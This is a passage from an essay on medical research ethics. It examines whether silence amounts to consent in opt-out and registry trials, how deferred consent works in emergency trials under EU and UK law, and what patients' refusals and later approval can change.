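Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, has revived tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent, which would count all three. His subject is the legitimacy of governments, which people can oppose in many ways over many years. When people get a single letter and a four-week deadline, the absence of dissent is much weaker evidence of agreement.

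### How many silent people know they are in a trial?

Simmons and Raz both hold that silence counts as agreement only if the person knows what her silence does. Two American experiments tested this with hypothetical trials.

*Comparison of Approaches for Notification and Authorization in Pragmatic Clinical Research* (Weinfurt, Bollinger and colleagues, 2017) showed adults online one of 24 scenarios in which a patient seeking ordinary care comes across a study. The scenarios varied in the kind of study and how patients heard about it, from general notice to a signed form. Among people assigned to general notice who read an explicit statement that they could opt out, 21 to 36% did not realise that they would be enrolled by default. Across all the scenarios, 20 to 55% of respondents misunderstood something about the study.

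In *Streamlined versus traditional consent for low-risk comparative effectiveness trials* (2022), Nancy Kass and colleagues randomised 2,618 adults to watch one of seven cartoon videos in which a patient called James hears from his doctor about a trial of two common blood-pressure drugs. In six of them, the doctor tells James that he will be in the trial unless he objects, and that he need not sign anything. In the seventh, a nurse takes him through a long form that he must sign. Among viewers of the opt-out videos, about 95% knew that the trial compared two drugs, and 87% knew that the drug would be chosen at random. But a quarter thought that James had to sign a form to join, though the doctor had told him otherwise. Among those who saw the seventh video, 97% correctly understood that he had to sign.

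This mistake matters more than the others because a patient who believes that nobody joins without signing will also believe that she can decline by doing nothing. She may throw the letter away to say no, and the investigators will enroll her.

The two experiments probably understate the problem for real mailed notices. Respondents had the text or video in front of them, and Kass and colleagues paid theirs $5 or $30, while real patients get the notice among bills and advertisements. But the experiments could also overstate the problem, because real patients have a personal reason to pay attention that respondents to an invented scenario lack.

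If 1,000 people receive a notice, do not object, and resemble the respondents whom Weinfurt and colleagues tested, between 210 and 360 of them do not know that they are in a trial. The true figure should be a little higher, because people who object must have known that they could, so excluding them raises the share who are unaware. If 10% of those notified object, as in NUDGE, between 233 and 400 of every 1,000 people who stay silent would not know that they are in a trial.

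These numbers apply only if everybody reads the notice. If only a fraction *r* of people read it, and a fraction *u* of those readers miss the rule about default enrolment, the number unaware of the rule is 1,000 × (1 − *r* × (1 − *u*)). The table leaves out the small correction for people who object. The reading rates are invented.

| Share who read the notice | Unaware, if 21% of readers miss the rule | Unaware, if 36% of readers miss it |
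|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 210 | 360 |
| Three in four | 408 | 520 |
| Half | 605 | 680 |
| One in four | 803 | 840 |

If fewer than about two-thirds of people read the notice, fewer than half of those who stay silent can have consented under either philosopher's definition, even at the lower error rate. A reading rate of one in four may be too high an estimate for a poster in a doctor's surgery, and is probably too low for a packet from the patient's own clinic.

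### Time to object, and the price of objecting

Simmons's other conditions are easier to meet, and NUDGE met them well. Refusing was easy, and people who refused lost only some text messages. The Yorkshire lung trial did worse. Its letters did not mention research, so people who ignored them could not have been agreeing to it unless they had also seen a poster. In the hypothetical fluid trial, Anna had only minutes to object after noticing the banner, and nobody told her when her time ran out. Her silence would not count as consent under any of the definitions above, except perhaps Cíbik's.

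When investigators accept objections until they lock a dataset or begin the analysis, patients have plenty of time to object but may not know the deadline unless someone tells them.

A patient usually loses little by refusing a trial of two standard treatments, since she gets one of them anyway. She is more likely to worry about annoying her doctor. Simmons would treat that worry like the board member's fear of missing his lift, though medical ethics is stricter. In the cartoon experiment, 94% of those who saw an opt-out video thought that James could easily say no, about the same share as among those who saw him handed a form. Adding a sentence to remind James that it was his choice made no difference. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the viewers were judging someone else's position, the cartoon doctor was courteous, and every video ended before James gave his answer.

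Trials that randomise whole wards can put patients in a position uncomfortably close to that of the passenger on Hume's ship. A patient in a Swedish intensive-care unit that has switched to fewer blood tests cannot sensibly leave. Even if the investigators let her object, her objection could cover her records and perhaps an extra test, but not the unit's routine. Unlike the passenger, she is probably in no danger, but she still has no real choice about staying, so her staying is no sign that she agrees with the routine.

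### Why few refusals do not show much agreement

Investigators often point to a low opt-out rate as a sign that patients approve. The rate is the product of three quantities:

refusal rate = (share who know they can refuse) × (share of those who are unwilling) × (share of those who act on it)

If everyone notified of a trial knows they can opt out, 10% are unwilling to take part, and all of them return the form, the refusal rate is 10%. If only 70% know, 30% of those are unwilling, and half of the unwilling return the form, the refusal rate is 10.5%. The rates are almost identical, but in the second trial, if the people who don't know are just as unwilling as the rest, about 195 of every 1,000 people notified are in the study against their wishes, compared with none in the first. The Yorkshire rate of 0.14% would be consistent with one person in ten objecting to the research, if only about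 one in 70 of the objectors knew how to opt out and did so.

Surveys disagree widely on how many of the people who stay silent would object. Weinfurt, in *Data on Different Approaches to Disclosure*, a summary for the NIH Collaboratory, reports that 28 to 49% of respondents to the online scenarios would decline to take part, whichever way they learned of the study. Only about 10% of the cartoon viewers said they would probably not join. The two groups considered different studies, and a friendly doctor explaining things on screen may win over people whom a written scenario would not. The difference between the 28 to 49% and the actual refusal rates is not the number of silent objectors, because people find it easy to decline an imaginary study, and the 10% does not confirm NUDGE either.

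People who opt out can be as poorly informed as people who stay silent, so the opt-out rate is not a reliable measure of informed disagreement either. Weinfurt notes that people tend to assume any medical study will mean extra visits and calls, even when the consent form says there will be none. That may explain why so many people who refused to join NUDGE worried about their time.

Investigators could measure agreement better by telephoning a random 200 of the silent enrollees and asking whether they had known about the trial and whether they minded. If 30% had not known, a sample of that size would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. The call would also give those people a real chance to leave. It would not suit every trial, since a call about missed screening is itself a reminder to get screened, but it could do little harm in a comparison of two standard drugs.

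### Is notice enough without consent?

Some ethicists would reply that silence doesn't have to count as agreement, because low-risk trials don't need consent in the first place. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy Kass argued in 2014 that a health system could run some low-risk randomised comparisons without asking each patient, if it had good oversight and told patients openly that it was always comparing treatments. On this view, offering an opt-out is a courtesy, and patients who miss the letter lose little. *Streamlined versus traditional consent* makes a related case that shortened consent should be acceptable when the study adds little risk, the treatments are already in wide use, and the differences between them are unlikely to matter to patients' values. On this account, respect also includes involving patients in the choice of studies, publishing what is under way, and changing care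 when the results come in. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* adds in support that these trials replace an arbitrary choice of treatment with a random one.

Scott Kim and Franklin Miller disagree, arguing that patients expect a doctor to choose for them in particular, and that random allocation departs from that expectation even when it adds no risk. They would still ask patients for consent, but briefly, which is the idea behind integrated consent. Whether they are right seems to depend on how arbitrary the doctor's choice would have been. A patient loses almost nothing to randomization if the doctor would have prescribed a drug because her teachers did, but loses something useful if the doctor would have chosen it because this patient travels a lot and will not manage two doses a day. An outsider usually cannot tell which is the case, and the patient can find out only if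 someone tells them about the trial.

Both camps have surveyed the public, always about hypothetical trials. In *Pragmatic Randomized Trials Without Standard Informed Consent?*, Nayak, Wendler and colleagues (2015), including Kim and Miller, asked 2,130 American adults in December 2014 to compare written consent with either general notification or spoken consent for low-risk trials. Respondents recommended a procedure to an ethics board and said which they would want for themselves. Dal-Ré, Carcas and colleagues (2017) used the same design in Spain, and report in *Patients’ beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* that majorities of the public in both countries favour written consent.

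Kass and colleagues object to evidence of this kind because people who see a familiar procedure next to an unfamiliar one tend to pick the familiar one. For that reason, the cartoon experiment showed each viewer only one procedure, and viewers found the opt-out conversation as respectful as the signed form. The criticism is fair, but Weinfurt and colleagues also showed each person a single procedure, and their respondents still found general notice less acceptable than spoken or written consent, which they rated about equally. In all six cartoon opt-outs, a doctor talked to the patient. Together, the experiments suggest that people care a good deal about the conversation and much less about the signature.

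In *Alternative consent models for comparative effectiveness studies*, Kass, Faden and colleagues brought together 137 patients for day-long sessions of presentations and discussion about comparing two blood-pressure drugs. For a randomised study, 70% liked opt-in, 65% liked opt-out, and 40% liked "general approval" in place of a choice about each study. Most still wanted a choice after spending a day hearing why such research matters from a team that included two leading defenders of lighter consent.

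For people with kidney failure, being told about a trial at all mattered most. In *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials*, Courtright, Halpern and colleagues (2017) surveyed 200 patients at 11 dialysis units around Philadelphia and 203 American kidney specialists. Each person said whether they would be willing to have their dialysis unit take part in each of eight versions of a hypothetical trial of blood-pressure treatment.

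| How patients would learn of the trial | Patients willing | Physicians willing |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 84% | 77% |
| Opt-out | 82% | 69% |
| Notice only | 81% | 62% |
| No notice | 66% | 36% |

Patients' support was practically the same across the first three rows and dropped only when there was no notice at all. Physicians' support fell at every step, and only about a third would accept a trial that told patients nothing. The patients' answers are weaker evidence of support for notice without consent than they appear, because the question was whether the unit should take part, not whether the procedure was right. Weinfurt and colleagues found that people's willingness to join did not vary with the procedure, even though their opinion of the procedure did. A patient may well agree to join a trial while disliking the way it enrolled her.

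Only 200 of the 465 eligible dialysis patients approached finished the survey. At one of the health systems in the cartoon experiment, 1,392 of the 1,936 patients approached declined even the screening questions. Studies of refusal therefore include few of the people who refuse research. In the dialysis survey, patients who distrusted the health system more were also less willing to have their unit take part, and distrustful patients are presumably the most likely to decline a survey. The ethics boards that reviewed the cartoon experiment saw no need to tell its participants that they were being randomised.

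In another survey that Weinfurt summarises, about two-thirds of Americans would be comfortable with an alternative to written consent if the research could not otherwise happen, though they would prefer a signed form where possible. Miller, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, found that 75.4% of 2,004 Americans would recommend approving a trial that seeks consent only from patients assigned to the new treatment, after randomisation. Fewer were happy to take part in such a trial themselves. Respondents who understood the design better were more likely to approve of it. This suggests that some of the resistance comes from confusion, though people who like research may also read about it more carefully.

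Even a large majority in favour does not settle the matter for the minority. Simmons noticed the same difficulty in Locke and his successors, who held that only a person's own consent can bind her but then let the majority consent for everyone else. If three-quarters of patients would accept being enrolled in a trial without being asked, an ethics committee has a good reason to allow it, but the remaining quarter still have not given permission. Telling participants about a trial and giving them a working way to opt out is therefore worthwhile even if one thinks consent is unnecessary. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* treats informing participants as a separate task with its own justification, and describes American trials whose investigators did so even though their ethics boards had waived consent.

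### Permission that patients no longer remember

In trials within cohorts, patients agree to future randomisation when they join the cohort. *Most patients reported positively or neutrally of having served as controls* followed up about 110 people who had been controls in one of two such trials, one of exercise after breast-cancer treatment and the other of extra radiation for rectal cancer. Two to six years after joining, 15% of them remembered agreeing to randomisation.

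Before hearing the trial's results, 47% of them felt positively about having been a control, 45% felt neutral and 2% felt negatively. They felt less positively about not having been told at the time, with 17% positive, 65% neutral and 11% negative. Learning the results changed little. A larger survey, *Oncology patients were found to understand and accept the Trials within Cohorts* design (2020), received replies from 482 of 610 cancer patients in cohorts of this kind, and 312 of those who replied had only recently joined. The understanding claimed in its title is better than the 15% would suggest, and the difference may be largely due to how recently the patients had joined.

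Forgetting does not cancel consent. A board member who agreed to meet on Tuesday and then forgot is still expected there. But the cohort members' agreement had no end date, and people who have forgotten it cannot use their right to withdraw. For 85% of these patients, several years of silence was no evidence of whether they still agreed. The investigators recommend keeping members engaged and aware of what they have consented to. A yearly letter might be enough if it reminded them that they may be serving as controls without notice, and that they can stop.

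## How does deferred consent work, and what can a later refusal undo?

A patient on a ventilator cannot read a poster or send back a form, so investigators cannot infer her wishes from her silence. They have to enrol her without an answer or leave her out of the trial. Under deferred consent, they enrol her and ask for consent to continue once the emergency has passed. If she has recovered, they ask her, and otherwise they ask someone close to her. By then the trial treatment has often ended, as it had with Anna's drip.

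### From a 1980 proposal to national rules

In 1980, Norman Fost, a paediatrician, and John Robertson, a lawyer, proposed deferring consent for intensive-care patients who could not decide for themselves. Resuscitation researchers soon adopted the idea in the Brain Resuscitation Clinical Trial. Doctors gave a single large dose of thiopental, a barbiturate, to about half of 262 people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest, to try to protect their brains. The drug made no clear difference. In 1986, Norman Abramson, Alan Meisel and Peter Safar defended the use of deferred consent in this research. Families could object when investigators spoke to them, but they could not undo a dose already given.

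American regulators rejected deferred consent in 1993, when the Office for Protection from Research Risks, which then oversaw federally funded research, told institutions that the rules required consent before a person entered a study and that later approval was no substitute. The objection is partly conceptual. On Simmons's definition, consent gives someone else a right to act, and nobody can give a right to do what has already been done. A patient may forgive what was done or be glad of it, but she can consent only to the rest of the trial. In 1996 regulators instead created the exception from informed consent, which relies partly on consulting the community beforehand.

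Canada, Australia and much of Europe kept deferred consent, usually on the understanding that the later request for consent covers only the rest of the study. Canada's national ethics policy allows emergency enrolment if the patient cannot decide and nobody authorised to decide for her can do so in time. The study must also offer her a realistic prospect of benefit, unless no effective standard treatment exists. Australian ethics committees accepted consent after enrolment in large intensive-care trials such as NICE-SUGAR, which compared two blood-sugar targets in 6,104 patients in several countries. In Europe, a 2001 directive on trials of medicines made no exception for emergencies, so some governments wrote their own. Britain and about half of EU member states changed their laws to let investigators enrol children without prior consent, according to *How parents and practitioners experience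 research without prior consent (deferred consent)*.

The practical argument for all these rules is that relatives are often absent and asking them takes time. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (El-Menyar, Khan and Al-Thani, 2026) cites a study of 332 people with severe injuries, only 28% of whom reached hospital with their next of kin. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* (Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues, 2020) reports a British study in which hospitals that could enrol patients without a relative's consent cut the average time to randomisation from 4.4 to 3.2 hours.

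### What EU and UK law require

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation now sets a common rule for trials of medicines. Article 35 lets investigators enrol a patient first and seek consent afterwards if all of these conditions hold:

- She has a sudden life-threatening or otherwise serious condition that leaves her unable to take in information and consent beforehand.
- There are scientific grounds to expect that taking part could bring her a direct and measurable clinical benefit.
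- Investigators cannot inform her legal representative and obtain consent within the time available for treatment.
- The investigator certifies that he knows of no earlier objection from her.
- The trial concerns the condition that prevents her from consenting, and investigators could run it only in emergencies.
- Taking part adds no more than minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment.

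Investigators must then seek consent without undue delay. If the patient or her representative refuses, the investigators must tell that person about the right to object to the use of data already collected. A patient can therefore refuse to continue without objecting to the use of her data, in which case her data may stay in the trial.

The condition about earlier objections protects only people who have told someone their views. Swiss law goes further and requires investigators to look for a statement of the patient's wishes about research. Guinchard and colleagues studied how this search worked in a trial of brain monitoring in 402 patients with impaired consciousness. Investigators found a clear statement of willingness for 52 of the 368 patients whose data they could analyse. Relatives supplied 50 of these statements, and two came from medical files. Patients with a known objection never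 entered the trial, so the study gives no count of them.

In UK trials of medicines, investigators may enrol patients who cannot consent if treatment is urgent, the trial requires urgent action, there is no reasonable way to obtain consent first, and an ethics committee has approved the procedure. They later seek consent from the patient or a legal representative, who decides on the patient's behalf. Other research on adults who lack the capacity to consent falls under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, and Northern Ireland has a similar Act. The research must concern the patient's condition and must not be possible to do as effectively with people who can consent. If it offers the patient no benefit, its risk must be negligible.

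The Mental Capacity Act normally requires investigators to consult someone about the patient's wishes before they enrol her. In an emergency they may instead get the agreement of a doctor not involved in the study or, if there is no time even for that, follow a procedure approved by the ethics committee. This permission ends when the urgency does, and they must then turn to a consultee. A consultee has less authority than a legal representative, and gives an opinion on what the patient would have wanted but does not consent for her.

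### UK-ROX, step by step

UK-ROX tested whether patients on ventilators do better with less oxygen. Too little oxygen damages organs, but too much may also do harm, and earlier trials gave inconsistent results. Martin, Shahid and colleagues (2024) describe the trial's procedure in *Evaluating the clinical and cost-effectiveness of a conservative approach to oxygen therapy*. UK-ROX was a registry trial, built into a national audit that covers every general adult intensive-care unit in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Although oxygen is a drug in the ordinary sense, the investigators did not run UK-ROX as a trial of a medicine, so the Mental Capacity Act governed enrolment.

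Doctors first checked that a patient was an adult, was on a ventilator after an emergency or after deteriorating in the unit, and was receiving extra oxygen. They excluded anyone for whom they thought one of the trial's two approaches to oxygen was clearly right or wrong. A computer assigned each patient to a group within 12 hours of her becoming eligible. In one group, staff gave as little oxygen as they could while keeping the patient's blood oxygen saturation at about 90%. In the other, they treated her as they normally would. Staff asked for permission at this stage only if the patient could still agree aloud.

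Once the emergency was over, research staff looked for a personal consultee, usually a relative, and asked whether the patient would have wanted to take part. If there was nobody suitable, they could ask a professional to act as a nominated consultee instead. When the patient recovered, staff asked her directly, and her decision was final even if the consultee had disagreed.

Her decision usually came too late to affect her treatment. The oxygen target applied until she left intensive care, where survivors stayed for a median of just over seven days, according to Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025) in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*. Many of them would have been sedated for much of that time. A consultee approached on the second day could still end the trial treatment, but a patient approached on a general ward could not. A patient could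 also only partly overrule a consultee's refusal. If a husband said no on day two and his wife said on day twelve that she would have been glad to take part, her agreement could restore her data but not the days of trial treatment she had missed.

When a patient or consultee refused consent, staff kept the data they had already collected unless the patient or consultee asked them to remove it. Staff also had approval to find out whether people who refused were alive after 90 days, the trial's main outcome. They took a person out of the trial completely only when asked to remove all of that person's data.

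Investigators enrolled 16,500 of 38,479 potentially eligible people in 97 units between May 2021 and November 2024. Sixty-six participants (0.4%) had all their data removed, and the investigators could not determine the main outcome for another 40. That left 16,394 people (99.4%) in the comparison of deaths at 90 days. Martin and colleagues had planned for 6% to refuse, withdraw or be lost to follow-up.

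The 0.4% counts only people who wanted everything deleted, so it does not measure refusal as a whole. The secondary outcomes give a better idea, because they required consent to link a participant's records. Data on deaths at 30 days are available for 15,022 of the 16,434 people in the main analysis, which leaves about 8.6% missing. Some of them probably refused, but others may never have given an answer, or their records may not have matched. The missing share was 9.5% in the low-oxygen group and 7.7% in the usual-care group, a gap that chance would very rarely produce in a trial of this size. Staff and families could know which treatment a patient had received, which may have affected how staff asked or how families answered. Collecting the main outcome from almost everyone prevented that difference from distorting the main result.

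By 90 days, 35.4% of the low-oxygen group and 34.9% of the usual-care group had died. After adjustment, the low-oxygen group had 0.7 percentage points more deaths, with a confidence interval from 0.7 points fewer to 2.0 points more. Patients enrolled without being asked were therefore probably not made much worse off by their assigned treatment, though the investigators could not have promised this beforehand. In FEAST, a trial of fluids for severely ill children in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, more than 10% of the children who received rapid fluids died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* describes how the FEAST team asked parents for written consent beforehand if the child was stable enough and the parents were not too distressed. Otherwise, the team asked for brief assent first and full consent afterwards. Assent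 gave parents a chance to refuse before treatment began, which UK-ROX patients and their families seldom had.

### What a refusal changes

PRESSURE, a British trial in 21 children's intensive-care units, has especially clear rules for handling refusals. It tests whether doctors can safely accept lower blood pressure in critically ill children on ventilators, and so use fewer drugs to raise it. After randomisation, investigators ask parents for consent as soon as the investigators judge it appropriate. In *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)*, Viola, Broomhall and colleagues (2026) allow for 10% of the 1,900 children to leave the trial through refusal or withdrawal. The effect of a refusal depends on what the parents refuse.

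| Parents' decision | Trial treatment | Data already collected | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to everything | Continues | Kept | Collected, and linked to national records |
| Stop the treatment but allow access to records | Stops | Kept | Collected, and linked to national records |
| Refuse both treatment and access to records | Stops | Kept | A minimal set, including the main outcome |
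| Ask for all data to be removed | Stops | Removed | None |

The third row will probably surprise parents. The trial's main outcome combines death with the number of days a child spends on a ventilator, up to day 30. A mother who refuses access to her son's medical records might reasonably assume that nobody will keep counting his days on the ventilator, but the minimal set includes them. To stop the counting, she has to know about the fourth option and ask for it. Investigators could easily fix this by reading out the options in the table to parents who have just refused, since the information matters most to them.

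None of the options can undo treatment already given. Suppose doctors keep a child's blood pressure lower than usual for two days, and his parents refuse consent on the third. Staff can return to their ordinary practice, but the refusal cannot reverse any benefit or harm from the two days of lower pressure and smaller doses.

Investigators keep the data because deleting it can distort the result, as it can in opt-out trials. *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase*, the protocol for a Dutch trial of clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, says that patients who suffer serious side effects may be more likely to refuse. Investigators in that trial must delete the data of anyone who refuses, which could make the drugs look safer than they are. They added an anonymous safety register that records bleeding in the brain and deaths in hospital for every randomised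 patient. Patients who refuse still contribute a little information, though much less than under the British rules.

Another Dutch trial has different rules for patients who refuse at the outset and those who change their minds. In *FLUid management and InDividualized resuscitation in Sepsis (FLUIDS)*, Ter Horst, ter Avest and colleagues (2025) plan to seek written consent within 30 days of a patient's arrival at the emergency department, with up to three attempts by telephone or post if she has already gone home. If she refuses when first asked, they delete her data, except what regulators require for safety reports. If she agrees and later withdraws, they keep the data already collected. This distinction fits the idea of consent better than the British practice does, because a patient who withdraws gave permission for the data collection, at least from the day she agreed, while one who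 refuses at the outset never did.

A trial that uses the Dutch approach loses some of its data, and the loss was measurable in a Swiss trial that compared continuous brain monitoring for 30 to 48 hours with two 20-minute recordings. Investigators had to drop 27 of the 402 patients, 24 because they or their relatives refused and three because their consent forms never came back. Swiss law required the investigators to destroy the data, so they could not examine why people had refused. The recordings were over by the third day, and only eight of the 132 patients who regained the ability to decide did so within the first four days, so for nearly everyone else a refusal could affect only the data.

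Refusal rates vary with the procedure as well as the treatment. Guinchard and colleagues compared their trial with six others in critically ill patients, in which refusals and withdrawals ranged from none of 400 people to 47 of 203. The trial with 47, a French study of drugs for prolonged seizures, required written consent from patients afterwards. Another French trial only informed relatives and let them object, and three of its 548 patients left. The treatments and illnesses differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the procedure, but it suggests that the number of refusals depends on how directly investigators ask for a decision, as it does in opt-out trials.

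### How many people agree afterwards?

*Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Canadian investigators asked for consent afterwards in two studies of brain scans. The studies tested whether an early scan of blood flow could predict death after a severe head injury or cardiac arrest. Patients had the scan soon after arrival, while doctors were still resuscitating them. It was not part of normal care and offered them no direct benefit. The investigators did not ask relatives beforehand, even those at the bedside, because the conversation would have delayed the scan.

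Of the 291 eligible people, 252 later gave consent or had someone give it for them, and five families refused. The investigators used a waiver from the ethics board for the other 34, mostly because they could not reach a relative despite repeated attempts. Patients with head injuries were younger and more often arrived alone, and more than a quarter were unidentified on arrival. Waivers were much more common in this group (16.3%) than among cardiac-arrest patients (2.2%). Almost everyone who answered agreed, but people with few contacts were the most likely to stay in the research without anyone speaking for them.

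In these studies, patients themselves gave only 51 of the 252 consents, and only three of 88 among those who had suffered a cardiac arrest. Spouses, parents, siblings, adult children and a few others gave the rest. Three-quarters of all consents came within a week. El-Menyar and colleagues report that investigators at Hamad Trauma Center in Qatar enrolled 163 patients by deferred consent or through next of kin in a trial of a drug for bleeding, and that 106 of them later completed consent themselves.

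Alcock and colleagues compare their rate with the 84% that a 2015 paper by Katie Harron and colleagues gives for deferred consent in emergency trials. That figure probably comes from CATCH, a British trial in children's intensive care, since several of the paper's authors also ran that trial. The CATCH investigators hoped to reduce bloodstream infections by comparing three kinds of tube for delivering drugs and fluids into a large vein: a standard one, one coated with heparin to prevent clots, and one impregnated with antibiotics. Children's units already used all three, according to *Making Co-Enrolment Feasible for Randomised Controlled Trials in Paediatric Intensive Care*.

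CATCH investigators asked parents for consent before planned surgery, or after randomisation if the child needed the catheter in an emergency. They enrolled and obtained consent for 1,485 children in 14 units, according to *Effect of impregnated central venous catheters on thrombosis in paediatric intensive care*. If the 84% consent rate is for the emergency route, about one in six of those families refused or never answered. When parents refused, research nurses routinely asked why, while making clear that parents did not have to give a reason.

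Parents in the emergency group of the CATCH trial heard about the study only after their child's catheter was in place. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Pediatric Central Venous Catheters in the UK*, their consent covered the use of their child's data, follow-up through routine records, and an extra half-millilitre of blood whenever doctors needed to test for infection. Parents could refuse each of these in full, but they could hardly refuse the catheter, because replacing it would have meant another invasive procedure for a very sick child. Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues found in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* that patients and relatives may approve of such arrangements when asked later, but their approval does not give them back the choice of treatment.

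### Patients who die before anyone can ask

Some patients die before investigators can get consent from them or from someone acting for them. This happened to 11% of patients in a trial that used blood lactate levels to guide sepsis treatment (Doughty, Deja and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)*). If investigators could use data only with consent, they would have to exclude these patients, and with them many of the deaths that a trial of emergency treatment is meant to count.

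Suppose investigators randomise 1,000 people, 500 to usual care and 500 to a new treatment. By the end, 150 people in the usual-care group and 125 in the treatment group have died. The risk of death is 30% with usual care and 25% with the new treatment, and dividing the second by the first gives a risk ratio of 0.83. Now suppose 55 people in each group, or 11%, died before anyone could ask about consent, and the investigators leave them out of the analysis. The second row of the table shows what they would report, and the last two rows show the results when different people are missing.

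| Who is removed | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with new treatment | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 of 500 (30.0%) | 125 of 500 (25.0%) | 0.83 |
| 55 early deaths from each group | 95 of 445 (21.3%) | 70 of 445 (15.7%) | 0.74 |
| 75 early deaths from usual care, 50 from new treatment | 75 of 425 (17.6%) | 75 of 450 (16.7%) | 0.94 |
| 10 survivors from usual care, 50 from new treatment | 150 of 490 (30.6%) | 125 of 450 (27.8%) | 0.91 |

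The treatment saved the same 25 lives in every row. In the second row it looks better than it is, because the investigators compare those 25 lives with a smaller number of deaths. Removing equal numbers of patients from both groups therefore does not keep the comparison fair. In the third row the treatment works by preventing early deaths, so excluding the patients who died early removes nearly all of its measured benefit. A Dutch intensive-care study by Jansen and colleagues, cited by Guinchard and colleagues, similarly found that a treatment's effect could be lost after the exclusion of patients without deferred consent.

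The last row concerns refusal, which has the opposite effect on death rates because usually only living patients or their representatives refuse. In the Swiss trial, all 27 people whose data investigators destroyed were long-term survivors, so the death rate among those who remained was too high. The comparison between treatments changes little if survivors refuse equally often in both groups, but it can change a lot if one treatment leads to more refusals, which is a real possibility when patients know which treatment they had.

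Most investigators keep the data of patients who die before anyone can consent. The Swiss ethics committee approved waivers for these patients, and for those whose doctors had decided to withdraw life support, partly to spare the families distress. Investigators analysed 134 of the 368 patients, more than a third, without anyone's consent. At Lausanne, where Guinchard and colleagues had the details, the main reasons were withdrawal of care and early death. Dutch authorities also allow investigators to keep the data, on legal grounds. *ICONIC study*, the protocol for a trial of oxygen targets, explains that a representative's authority ends when the patient dies, so investigators no longer need a signature and may use the data.

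### Whether anyone tells the family

Keeping the data protects the trial's result, but it can leave families unaware that there was a trial. British law does not require investigators to tell them. Doughty and colleagues screened 21 trials of emergency and critical care across three hospital trusts in Liverpool to find out how many planned to do so. Eleven had stopped recruiting or had no protocol available. Of the other ten, only two, one of them UK-ROX, had a process for telling bereaved relatives. The sample is very small and comes from one city, and not all of those ten trials enrolled people without prior consent.

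Doughty and colleagues then tested a way of telling families that a relative who died had been in a trial. In England and Wales, a senior doctor called a medical examiner reviews every death that does not go to a coroner, and the examiner's office usually telephones the family. In one hospital trust, an examiner's officer used that call to tell relatives about the trial. Eleven of the 15 eligible relatives took part in the survey, and eight of them had not known about the trial. Six wanted more information, most of them by email rather than another telephone call, and four did not.

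The investigators also interviewed 18 bereaved relatives, 21 research and clinical staff, and 14 medical examiners or their officers. Most relatives wanted the chance to find out, preferably within a week of the death. Some thought the knowledge could comfort a family, while others worried that being told without asking would be too much in the first days of grief. One doctor described a family who learned of a trial and directed their anger at it, which led to a difficult inquest and the loss of an experienced research nurse. But staff also pointed out that relatives who request the medical records may find the trial there and think it had been concealed.

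Examiners mostly opposed doing the job themselves, because their role depends on independence from the hospital's other work. Those concerns led the investigators to drop their plan to extend the telephone survey to other trusts. The investigators recommend that staff first tell relatives that the hospital does research and ask whether they would like someone to check if the patient took part. Relatives who say yes would get the details in whatever form they choose, from someone who can answer questions.

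This seems a sensible compromise, though the evidence for it is thin. Only five of the 18 relatives said that their family member had been in research, so most had to imagine getting the news. People who volunteer to talk about research may also view it more favourably than those who don't. An earlier British survey, *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think*, by Gamble, Nadel and colleagues (2012), asked families of children who had had meningitis or a related blood infection about disclosing a trial after a child's death. Only 19 of the 63 bereaved families replied.

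A family that accepts the offer may learn about the trial without gaining any say in it. In the Dutch stroke trial, if a patient dies before consent, investigators tell the patient's representative about the trial. A widow may be glad to be told, and she can ask what the drug was and why nobody telephoned her earlier, but her husband's data stay in all the analyses.

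## Does approval afterwards show that patients were respected?

Most people who learn they were enrolled in an emergency trial without being asked say they do not mind. Investigators often cite this in defence of deferred consent. The strength of that defence depends on how far approval can justify an enrolment that has already happened.

### Permission for the past

Fost and Robertson proposed deferred consent in 1980. Tom Beauchamp objected the same year, in *The Ambiguities of 'Deferred Consent'*, that consent cannot authorise what has already happened, and the research ethicist Robert Levine made the same objection in 1991. On this view, as on Simmons's definition of consent, a patient asked partway through a trial can give permission only for the rest of it.

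Some people who defend the practice accept the point. In *Fifteen-minute consultation*, which advises doctors on trials in critically ill children, Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015) call "deferred consent" a misnomer because the child has already had the trial treatment before anyone tells the parents. They prefer "research without prior consent". Investigators begin without consent, as they would under a waiver, so the urgency of treatment and an ethics committee's approval have to justify starting. Whether anything investigators do later can add to that justification remains open.

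Researchers can tell people what happened and ask them what should happen next. Woolfall and colleagues advise staff to wait until the emergency is over, find out from the child's nurse how the parents are coping, and begin by asking how the child is. Staff then explain why nobody could ask beforehand, make clear that parents may refuse the use of their child's data without any effect on care, and give them a night to think about it if possible.

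Parents are owed an honest explanation, and giving them one shows respect even if it makes them angry. Approval is therefore a poor measure of this kind of respect. It would be more useful to know how many people learned about the trial, understood it and had a real chance to refuse the rest of it.

Staff can also affect how much is left to refuse. In CATCH, the British trial of catheters in children's intensive care, the protocol let staff take a little extra blood for research before parents of emergency patients had agreed. *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)* reports that nurses had refused to take this blood at three of the four hospitals whose staff discussed it in focus groups. None of the parents interviewed minded the extra blood being taken. The nurses' caution still made sense, because parents cannot refuse a sample that staff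 have already taken.

### Would the patient have said yes?

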